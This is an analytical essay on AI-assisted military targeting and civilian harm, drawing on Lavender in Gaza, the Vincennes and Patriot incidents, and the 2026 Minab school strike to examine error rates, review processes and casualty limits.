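A military can also cap the total number of civilians its strikes endanger. Israel reportedly set a daily limit of 500 in October 2023 and lifted it after two days, according to Ynetnews' summary of the New York Times investigation. At three bystanders per strike, the limit would have allowed about 166 strikes a day. Israeli military sources told the Times that the cap was a precaution to limit the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, said that officers might have understood it as a quota. The cap could have restrained busy units while encouraging others to use up the allowance.

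The supply of targets had also limited the number of strikes. Ynetnews reports that the military used up its pre-war list within days and then relied heavily on AI to find more. From November 2023, the military reportedly dropped fewer bombs and halved the number of civilians that officers could endanger in low-priority strikes, which would reduce both N and b. The IDF confirmed that its rules had changed after 7 October but said its methods had consistently complied with the law.

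The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, according to a White House count cited by Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (Dorsey and Moffett, Lieber Institute, 2026) argues that AI produces more targets but does not necessarily make targeting more accurate. It cites reports of around 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran. If American strikes on those targets caused all of these deaths, the average would be about 0.13 per target. This is not a reliable measure of American practice, because Dorsey and Moffett do not say whose strikes killed these people or over what period. But it does show how a low average can still add up to many deaths.

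Faster targeting does not always increase the total number of strikes. An air force with a fixed list of radar sites may finish sooner, and a shorter war could spare civilians. The danger to civilians is greater when software can keep adding targets, as Lavender could whenever officers lowered the cut-off.

Commanders therefore need to watch both total civilian deaths and the rate of harm. CNA, an American research organisation that studies military operations, did this for the international force in Afghanistan. It defined the rate as the share of strikes that harmed civilians. In January 2011 its analysts noticed that the rate was rising for several types of operation and alerted headquarters, which changed how it conducted them. Both the rates and the number of casualties then fell, according to *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022).

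### Where the model is too simple

Suppose a military adds a second reviewer, and each reviewer alone would catch half of the mistakes. If they catch mistakes independently, a quarter will get through. But if both rely on the same misleading phone records, the second may miss every mistake the first misses, and half would still get through.

Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, describe a case in which one mistaken judgement became evidence for the next. In November 2016, an American special operations task force was looking for an explosives factory north of Raqqa, Syria. It mistook white bags in a walled compound for ammonium nitrate, an explosives ingredient. After bombing a truck that had left the compound, operators thought they saw secondary explosions, treated these as confirmation, and got approval to bomb three buildings. The military's review found no ammonium nitrate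 and no secondary explosions, and concluded that the site was probably a cotton gin. The task force maintained that it was still a lawful target because Islamic State earned money from cotton.

By contrast, Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road and suspected they were planting a bomb. The crew had time to move and look from another angle, and saw that the two people were children. The second view helped because it provided new information.

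The settings also affect one another. Kahn and colleagues warn that pressure to decide faster could lead officers to delegate decisions to a system even when they know it makes errors. Raising N can therefore lower d. It can also raise e, since the best-supported targets usually come first. Suppose a second batch of 1,000 nominations is 25 percent wrong and hurried reviewers catch only a tenth of the mistakes. With b still at 3, this batch kills 3,150 civilians and 750 fighters. The civilians killed include 225 misidentified people, compared with 80 in the first batch.

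In the formula, b is the average number of bystanders who actually die, so using the bystander limit as b would also be a mistake. The average can be far below the limit if most strikes endanger few people, or above it if forecasts are too low. Lewis and Ilachinski report that in most of the cases they reviewed, the attackers had not anticipated any civilian harm.

The bombing of Hawija is an extreme example. Khan reported in The New York Times, in an article reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, that the Dutch would carry out only strikes with no expected civilian casualties. American planners reworked the attack until their model forecast none, but a military investigation found that the strike killed as many as 70 civilians. An average also hides how unevenly deaths are spread across strikes. A hundred strikes that kill three bystanders each have the same b as 99 that kill none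 and one that kills 300.

Mistaken strikes may also kill more bystanders than correct ones. At the sites Khan visited in Iraq and Syria, attackers had mistaken civilians for the enemy in 17 percent of incidents, but those incidents produced almost a third of the casualties. If mistaken strikes in the original example killed six bystanders each instead of three, the total would rise from 3,020 to 3,260. But Khan's sites were not a random sample of strikes, so the real difference could be larger or smaller.

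Finally, some strikes fail to kill their target, and protecting bystanders can make this more likely. In 2014 the Israeli military warned the neighbours of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior member of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, before it attacked his house. Everyone left, including al-Najjar, and nobody was hurt. On 10 October 2023 it bombed a house he was visiting without any warning, killing him and 20 members of his extended family, Ynetnews reports.

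Other precautions seem to have had few military drawbacks. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), an American military study by Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, found that efforts to protect civilians in Afghanistan had no apparent negative effect on the mission or the safety of friendly forces. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, adds that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. Better intelligence could explain both changes, so this does not prove that restraint caused the success, but it is evidence against the idea that sparing a civilian always means missing a fighter.

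### Is it enough to make fewer mistakes than people?

People also misidentify targets, so a recommender could be wrong quite often and still be an improvement. If it found the same targets with half the mistakes, and nothing else changed, refusing to use it would lead to more deaths.

CNA has done the most extensive research on the human side of this comparison, analysing about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm. Between 2006 and 2008, American and international forces in Afghanistan tried to reduce civilian harm, but the number of incidents kept rising. The forces had assumed that civilians were being killed in attacks on valid targets nearby. CNA found that in about half of the incidents, troops had mistaken civilians for the enemy and attacked them.

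Lewis and Ilachinski divide these mistakes into two kinds. In a misperception, a civilian's appearance or behaviour makes him look like a threat. In a misassociation, someone attaches information about a real target to the wrong person, as when a surveillance crew following a militant's car loses track of which car is his. Lavender reportedly made both kinds of mistake, flagging a civil defence worker whose habits resembled a militant's and a man using a militant's old phone.

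But CNA's figure of half is a share of the incidents that harmed civilians, not of all strikes, so it cannot be compared with Lavender's reported error rate of 10 percent. If half of those incidents involved misidentification, the error rate across all strikes would depend on how many harmed civilians: it would be 1 percent if 2 percent of strikes did, and 10 percent if 20 percent did.

Even the share of harmful incidents varies widely between studies.

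| Source | Operations | Share involving misidentification |
|---|---|---|
| McNeal | US operations with collateral damage | 70% |
| Lewis and Ilachinski | Afghanistan | About 50% |
| Khan, site visits | Airstrikes in Iraq and Syria | 17% |
| Khan, Pentagon records | Airstrikes in Iraq and Syria | 4% |

Some of this variation reflects different kinds of fighting, but some probably comes from how thoroughly anyone investigated. Lewis and a colleague wrote in a dissenting footnote to a 2018 Pentagon study that the military was likely to undercount misidentifications when it had few troops on the ground. Drone video may show that a man died without showing that he was a farmer rather than a fighter.

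McNeal's figures give a rough error rate for one human process. If fewer than 1 percent of preplanned American operations caused collateral damage and 70 percent of those cases involved misidentification, then fewer than 0.7 percent of the operations involved a known misidentification. Lavender's 10 percent is much higher, but the American figure leaves out undiscovered mistakes and comes from carefully prepared operations. A fairer comparison would be with the error rate of Israeli analysts assessing the same tens of thousands of suspected junior militants, but nobody has published that rate.

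A fair test has to use the same targets. Many of the mistakes in Afghanistan happened when troops fired in self-defence, for instance at a driver who had not stopped at a checkpoint. A soldier might have seconds to decide, whereas a recommender can search months of records for a man asleep at home. Lewis's study of airstrikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011 has a similar problem. According to Common Dreams (2013), it found that drone strikes were about ten times as likely per engagement to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. That undermined the Obama administration's claim that drones were more precise. Counting per engagement adjusts for the number of strikes but not for the difficulty of the targets, and the drones may have had harder ones.

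A before-and-after comparison of civilian deaths can isolate the effect of the software only if the limits on bystander deaths also stay the same. Israel reportedly raised its limits and expanded its use of AI within the same few weeks, so a comparison there cannot separate the two effects. Comparisons of civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven need to allow for rule changes too.

Civilian harm also depends on the number of strikes. Suppose analysts make 200 nominations, 10 percent of them wrong, and reviewers catch half of the mistakes. The military then adopts software that is wrong only 5 percent of the time but produces 1,000 nominations, and its busier reviewers catch a fifth of the mistakes. If every remaining nomination leads to a strike, strikes on wrong targets rise from 10 to 40. If each strike kills three bystanders in both cases, bystander deaths rise from 570 to 2,970.

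| | Analysts | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations | 200 | 1,000 |
| Misidentified people killed | 10 | 40 |
| All civilian deaths | 580 | 3,010 |
| Fighters killed | 180 | 950 |
| Civilian deaths per fighter | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The software makes half as many mistakes per nomination, yet five times as many civilians die. Its defenders could reply that it also kills five times as many fighters, so the number of civilians killed per fighter is unchanged. This argument is reasonable if killing the extra fighters matters as much as killing the first 180. It is much weaker if the military had previously thought the extra fighters too unimportant to track.

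Lewis doubts that militaries will use greater precision to reduce harm. Speaking of new weapons and other capabilities, he told Khan that "we don't use them to buy down risk for civilians" and that the military instead uses them to make attacks it could not have made before.

AI could also protect civilians without adding any nominations. Lewis and Ilachinski propose software that warns operators when someone walks into the target area, when the operators have started following the wrong vehicle, or when a building has changed since the collateral damage estimate. Such warnings could raise d or lower b. But in 2022 they saw no sign that militaries were choosing capabilities for their value in protecting civilians.

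## The Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot batteries in 2003

Armed forces learned how targeting errors kill people from air defence, long before Lavender. Air defence computers track approaching aircraft and missiles, and the crew may have only minutes or seconds to decide whether to fire. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. In the 2003 Iraq war, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly jets, and the pilot of a third jet fired on a Patriot battery.

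### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Its Aegis combat system used radar, computers and shared displays to track many aircraft and ships at once. At 06:47 GMT, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian military also used. Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05, and the first missile hit the airliner 38 seconds later.

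In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed the engagement from the ship's data tapes, which show that the airliner climbed throughout its flight.

| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude recorded by Aegis (feet) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | Radar detects the aircraft |
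| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | Crew members hear a report of an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship reports that it intends to fire at 20 miles |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Rogers decides to fire later in this minute |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The missile hits |

In the last half-minute or so before Rogers fired, he heard a petty officer call out over the ship's internal circuit that the aircraft's altitude was falling. Several other crew members later remembered it at between 6,000 and 8,000 feet around the time the ship fired. Fogarty traced one such memory, of 7,800 feet, to a reading from 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the airliner was falling towards the sea.

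In radio warnings, the crew had correctly given the aircraft's altitude as 7,000 feet at 06:51, and as 9,000 and then 10,000 feet a minute later. Some operators were therefore reading out rising altitudes shortly before a colleague began reporting a descent.

The belief that the aircraft was an F-14 came from a different reading. Ships identify aircraft partly by sending a radio query, which a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code. The airliner answered with a type of code that both civilian and military aircraft use. But an operator also saw a military code associated with Iranian F-14s, which the Aegis computer never recorded for the airliner. He had aimed his query at the airport as the airliner took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds, because the equipment did not move the query with the aircraft. The U.S. Department of Defense report concludes that a military aircraft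 on the ground could have sent the code.

### What the crew had time to check

About seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire, but Rogers knew of a possible threat for only the last three minutes and 40 seconds. For much of that time he was focused on the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, so the ship turned sharply at 30 knots to aim the other, and the turn threw books and equipment off the desks in the control room.

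The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers shared could not show altitude, so checking it meant glancing at a small numerical display. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote that the officer advising Rogers on air threats had one directly in front of him and did not look at it.

The small display also gave no rate of climb or descent, so operators had to calculate it by comparing readings. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, he ended up screaming at his boss about it, and the system was deployed without one.

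One officer saw the aircraft climbing slowly, jumped up and told Rogers it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. An operator had also checked the airline timetable, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late.

The ship got no answer to its warnings. It sent some on a military distress frequency that, according to the command's own briefing, airliners would not answer. It sent others on the civilian distress frequency, which Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor during the climb. The warnings also did not make clear to pilots which aircraft the ship was calling.

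The Vincennes crew had some reason to believe the aircraft was an F-14. Iran had moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas on 25 June, and F-14s had flown a patrol from there every day since. On the previous two days the patrol had begun at about 07:00 GMT, 13 minutes later in the morning than Flight 655 took off. In the month before, US ships in the region had issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners.

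But Rogers also had to judge whether the aircraft was attacking. The Iranian air force had made no confirmed attack on shipping since February, so none of those 125 challenges had preceded one. The captain of the USS Sides, about 18 miles away, decided the same aircraft was not a threat. He noted that it was not heading for his ship, that it was emitting no detectable radar signals and that F-14s had little ability to attack ships. His decision was easier than Rogers', since the aircraft was flying towards the Vincennes, which was also in a gunfight.

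### The rule that allowed Rogers to fire

The United States revised its rules of engagement in the Gulf after an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked another American ship, the USS Stark, in May 1987. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the new rules made clear to captains that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them. A regional order read, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

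The rules still required positive identification before a ship fired on an aircraft, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. Rogers relied on hostile intent, which he had to infer from the aircraft's behavior. A local instruction also told crews to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

Under these rules, it was hard to establish that an airliner was not a threat. An attacker might hide in a civilian air corridor, a military aircraft could send a civilian transponder code, and an F-14 could attack with its radar off, so neither the corridor, the code nor the absence of radar signals was enough to clear an aircraft. At a news conference reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe said Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" that the aircraft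 had not come to join the fight.

Crowe used this reasoning to defend Rogers. He argued that the false F-14 code and the false descent probably did not change the outcome, because the aircraft would have remained a possible threat without them. If he was right, the rules put any silent airliner on that course in grave danger, even if the ship's crew read every display correctly. Rogers did show some restraint, since he had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited until the aircraft was much closer.

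### Scenario fulfilment and the inquiry's verdict

Fogarty asked a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the crew's reports contradicted the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect a particular event unconsciously distort new information to fit it. Once the petty officer believed an F-14 was attacking, he may have perceived a descent because an attacking fighter would descend.

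Fogarty thought the petty officer might instead have confused altitude with range, which really was falling, or called out ranges that others took for altitudes. *Machine Failing* says that later examinations put more weight on information overload and unwieldy displays.

Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway's theory concerns track numbers, the labels that ships use to share information about an aircraft. The Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474, but the system then adopted the number that the USS Sides had given it, 4131. A few minutes later, 4474 belonged to an American naval aircraft far to the south-east. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have got the naval aircraft's data instead of the airliner's.

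The tapes give this theory some support. At 06:52 an operator called up 4474 for five seconds, when the aircraft with that number was flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots, although it never exceeded about 385. Fogarty ruled out a related fault, in which two aircraft share one number at the same time, but this confusion could have happened without it. The tapes did not record what Rogers and his closest advisers had called up on their own consoles, so they can neither confirm nor rule out the theory.

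The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed, that Rogers had acted prudently given what he was told, and that nobody in the US Navy had been negligent. It said Iran shared the blame for letting an airliner fly towards a battle. It also said Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in his computers.

Critics of the inquiry can point to its lack of independence. Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, appointed his own director of policy and plans, Fogarty, to investigate them. President Reagan called the shooting "a proper defensive action" on the day it happened, before Fogarty had interviewed anyone, in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988). Fogarty recorded that the Vincennes entered Iranian waters during the gunfight but found that Rogers had applied the rules of engagement correctly.

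Crist thought the false report of a descent might have been "pivotal", and he criticised the air-warfare adviser for passing it on unchecked. The only recorded punishment was an administrative censure, and a memo in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) shows that Crist was ordered to withdraw it. The released copy omits the name of the person censured.

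*Machine Failing* makes a different criticism, that the inquiry overlooked the people who bought and built Aegis. The inquiry's report mentions Rogers more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the system's main contractor. Before the shooting, government auditors had found that crews in Aegis trials could guess the direction, timing and type of the test threats, so the trials did little to show how a crew would cope with a surprise.

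Fogarty recommended that the large screens be able to show altitude and that the transponder query follow the selected aircraft. He suggested that live missile exercises include drones flying like airliners near simulated enemies. He also proposed that the United States ask the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, to revise the air routes over the Gulf. Crowe added that the screens should show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, much as Jaffe had wanted.

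Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement, but Crist promised to correct the instruction that labelled every aircraft from Iran an assumed enemy. This correction mattered at least as much as the new displays, because the label meant that the airliner was presumed hostile until shown to be civilian.

### Three Patriot incidents in Iraq

A Patriot battery uses a radar, a control station and several missile launchers to shoot down missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He argues that so much automation suited Safeguard but not Patriot,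 which operates in lower and more crowded skies where misidentification is more likely.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The battery fired, killing both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that he hit a radar and nobody was hurt.

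About a week after that, Patriot computers reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Several Patriot radars close together could interfere with one another and produce such false tracks. The battery launched an interceptor, which found no missile but detected an American F/A-18 nearby and destroyed it. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names the dead pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White.

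The crews had little time to question these classifications. A British inquiry, quoted in *Machine Failing*, found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide. A ballistic missile can leave even less time, and Hawley considers the details of such an engagement too complex and fast for people to control directly.

To gain time after the Tornado's loss, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. When the false missile appeared, the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer wanted only to prepare. But because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Standby let people prevent a launch only if they remembered that making the launchers ready could fire them.

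The rules of engagement made the computer's classification decisive. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, the Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, but had no assigned role against aircraft. A Tornado correctly classified as an aircraft would have been outside both tasks. Once the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, the crew could fire in self-defence.

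### Warnings before the war

The Board found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed "very poorly". The system sends a coded query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The same failures had appeared in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix them. *Machine Failing* adds that pilots already feared flying near Patriot batteries because the radars locked on to them so often.

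Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992. Near misses with friendly aircraft had been reported in the 1991 Gulf War, and similar incidents occurred in later tests. He says the Army nevertheless cut training and used less experienced crews. After the 2003 shootings, he gave the 1992 paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. One of the inquiry's technical specialists told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

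The Army's confidence came partly from inflated results. After the 1991 war it claimed that Patriots had intercepted 45 of 47 Iraqi Scud missiles. It later lowered its estimate to 79 percent of those fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 percent of those fired at Israel. According to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003), government auditors put the figure at 9 percent and the Israeli military at 2 percent. Even a true success rate of 95 percent would not have justified trusting Patriot's classifications, because none of these figures measured how often it would mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile.

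The Army also had good reason to want a system that fired quickly. In 1991 a software timing error caused a Patriot battery to miss a Scud that hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. In 2003 the Army had to consider that Iraqi missiles might carry chemical weapons.

### Why a rare error became likely

Patriot faced nine enemy ballistic missiles in the 2003 war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. It estimated that the approximately 60 deployed batteries had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft.

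Suppose there were two million, and that errors occurred independently. The table shows what different error rates would have produced.

| Chance of a wrong shot per observation | Expected wrong shots | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 | 86% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.2 | 18% |

A system that was wrong once in a million observations would therefore have been more likely than not to shoot down a friendly aircraft. With so low a base rate of enemy missiles, a few errors also made up a large share of the shots. Patriot engaged nine real missiles and two friendly jets, so 18 percent of its engagements were mistakes. (*Machine Failing* gives 25 percent, but it counts the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot did not fire.)

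If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2 percent of the engagements. The Board said that a largely automatic system would be needed against heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to this war. Patriot did its main job well, since none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. The question for commanders was whether they could have kept most of that protection while giving people more control over the rare shot at an ambiguous target.

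### What the inquiries changed

The Defense Science Board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. It blamed poor identification of friendly aircraft, weak links between air defence units, and a mode of operation in which crews learned to trust the software. It recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, repairs to the identification system, and displays and training that gave operators more control.

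The Army's inquiry criticised training that relied on "rote drills". It also recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

The quickest and bluntest reform came after the F/A-18 was lost, when the US Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The batteries did not fire again in that war. The rule protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley notes that there is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile arrives. Iraq fired no more missiles at areas the batteries were defending, so nobody found out how much damage the new rule would have allowed.

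The Army later added checks before firing and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short, that the Army still reassigned operators before they became proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

### Correct data misread, and a wrong label trusted

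On the Vincennes, Aegis measured the airliner's altitude correctly, but the crew reported it wrongly. In the Patriot shootings, the computers misclassified a Tornado jet and reported a missile that was not there, and the operators accepted both results. Telling crews to trust the machine more might have saved the airliner but would not have saved the Tornado, while telling them to trust their own judgement more could have had the opposite effect.

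The contrast between the two cases is imperfect. Aegis did not identify types of aircraft, and the false F-14 report began with equipment that made it easy to attach one aircraft's code to another. The Patriot crews were not simply careless either, because they had been taught to rely on the software and had little other information.

In both cases, better information existed outside the unit that fired. Two men on the Sides had recognised Flight 655 as a commercial flight, but Fogarty's timeline records no message to the Vincennes saying so. Other coalition radars covered the skies over Iraq, but the Board found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with weak communication links even to its own headquarters.

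### How defensive fire differs from target nomination

The crews in 1988 and 2003 believed something was about to hit them or the people they were protecting. The airliner was approaching the Vincennes at five or six miles a minute, and if it had been attacking, waiting could have killed the crew. Someone nominating a man at home as a target rarely has to decide that quickly.

Air defence crews also use different evidence from target recommenders. A crew judges what an object is doing now, and can call it on the radio or watch whether it turns away, while a recommender uses past records and the person it marks has no chance to respond.

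Air defence mistakes are also easier to discover than mistakes in target recommendation. The crew of the Vincennes reported at 07:19 GMT that they had shot down an F-14, but within hours their commanders learned that an airliner was overdue in Dubai. The two jets that the Patriot crews shot down belonged to their own side, which knew they were missing. If software wrongly marks a man as a militant and a bomb kills him at home, the military may record a successful strike, and nobody on its side has a reason to look for the mistake.

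## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, during the school day. The US military had about ten years to notice that the building had become a school, whereas the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries had only minutes or seconds to catch a mistake. The Pentagon had not released its investigation by late October, so much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters.

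### From naval base to school

The school stood on the same block as buildings of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) navy, in a building that had once been part of the navy's base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite pictures that a fence separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. The nearby watchtowers disappeared, and the school gained three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* adds that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), which summarises a CNN investigation, reports that a picture from December 2025 shows dozens of children in the yard.

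The naval base was still a lawful target, but the school was not.

### How the mistake got past each check

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which provides intelligence to the US armed forces, maintains a database of thousands of possible targets. Each entry has an agency or command that is supposed to keep it up to date. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command, which ran the war, was probably responsible for the school's entry.

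In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

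The Decoder also reports that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence and entrances had been there for at least three years, so the age of the imagery alone would not explain the mistake. Reviewers may have checked that the building was still standing without checking what it was used for.

Central Command officers used the DIA's entry to create coordinates for the strike. The New York Times reports that intelligence officers are expected to check older entries against imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures. In March, investigators still did not know why nobody had caught the error at this stage.

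*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that people normally review each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A commander can also ask for vetting, an optional re-examination by intelligence agencies. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it for the Minab strike.

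Specialists in civilian harm might have caught the mistake too, since they help compile no-strike lists and tell planners where civilians gather. Harici reports that Hegseth's cuts had reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that these specialists did not assess the site before the strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

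The missiles were accurate. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, examined satellite pictures of the school and at least six damaged IRGC buildings. He called the strikes "picture perfect" in a New York Times analysis that Pan-African News Wire (2026) republished. His assessment suggests that the school was misidentified as a target, rather than hit by a missile that missed the base.

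Reported death tolls range from 157 to 182. The lowest comes from a UN fact-finding mission, which counted 123 children among the dead, according to EconoTimes. The highest, from Iranian state media, consists of 168 children and 14 adults. Iranian officials told reporters in March that at least 175 people had died, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* puts the toll at 165 or more. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died, but did not present this as a final count. The mission's figure is probably the safest to use because it is recent and comes from neither side in the war.

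### The age of intelligence as a cut-off

The target databases also contained warnings about old intelligence. Cohen writes in the CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings that information about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that bypassing the warnings contributed directly to the strike on the school. According to Harici, a target needed a senior officer's approval to be added to a strike list.

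A White House official replied that the investigation was continuing and that the United States does not target civilians, but did not address the warnings. Central Command declined to comment.

Analysts had thousands of targets to update before the war. They started with moving targets and places that posed an immediate threat to US forces, and left fixed installations for later. This protected American troops, since a missile launcher can move within hours. But when the war began, the entry for the base beside the school still relied on information more than ten years old.

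A maximum age for intelligence works much like a score cut-off. Someone decides how old an entry may be before staff must verify it again, and a looser limit puts more targets on the list, with more mistakes among them. Suppose that 2 percent of military sites become civilian each year. After t years, the share of originally correct entries that are now wrong is

1 − 0.98^t

The rate is 2 percent after one year, about 10 percent after five and 18 percent after ten. The table applies these rates to an invented list.

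| Age of entry | Entries | Wrong entries | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 700 | 14 | 2% |
| Ten years | 300 | 55 | 18% |
| Whole list | 1,000 | 69 | 7% |

A commander who enforces a two-year limit has 700 targets to strike, 14 of them wrong, until analysts verify the rest. Overriding the limit gives the commander 43 percent more targets but almost five times as many mistakes. The 7 percent average is also far below the error rate among the old entries.

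The military has not published how often sites actually change use. An age limit can also fail, because a careless review can make an entry look recent without correcting it.

Checking the old entries might not have taken long. If comparing an entry with a recent picture and searching for the site online took half an hour, 100 analysts working ten hours a day could have checked 3,000 targets in a day and a half. Proper verification might have taken far longer, but commanders could still have left unverified buildings off the first day's list. The naval base would still have been there the next day, although its crews and boats might have left.

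The opening strikes hit 1,000 targets on the first day, and Admiral Cooper described them as nearly double the scale of the 2003 assault on Iraq, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). If the school had been the only mistake among those targets, 99.9 percent of the list would have been correct, and that one mistake would still have killed more than 150 people. There may have been other mistakes. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported* found that the strikes also hit a nearby health clinic, which The Washington Post says had been walled off from the surrounding buildings since 2022.

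### Why the casualty estimate could not catch the error

Between 170 and 264 pupils were at the school, according to Just Security. If planners followed the American method, their casualty forecast excluded everyone inside, as in the earlier example of a house wrongly recorded as a barracks, so even a limit of zero bystander deaths would not have protected the pupils.

Attacking at night could have spared the children. The method uses a lower figure for schools at night, but only for buildings that staff know are schools, so it gave planners no reason to wait until night.

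An analyst mapping the surrounding buildings might have noticed the sports field, but the casualty calculation did not require the analyst to question the target itself.

### The dispute over AI's part

Officials told The New York Times in March that investigators had examined whether AI was at fault, but that ordinary human error was the more likely cause. Albergotti's sources blame the people who gather intelligence, study satellite pictures and build target lists. These sources argue that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can compare far more information, and that even an internet search could have found the school.

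Similar mistakes happened long before Maven. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The Decoder reports that the main US target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and that its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

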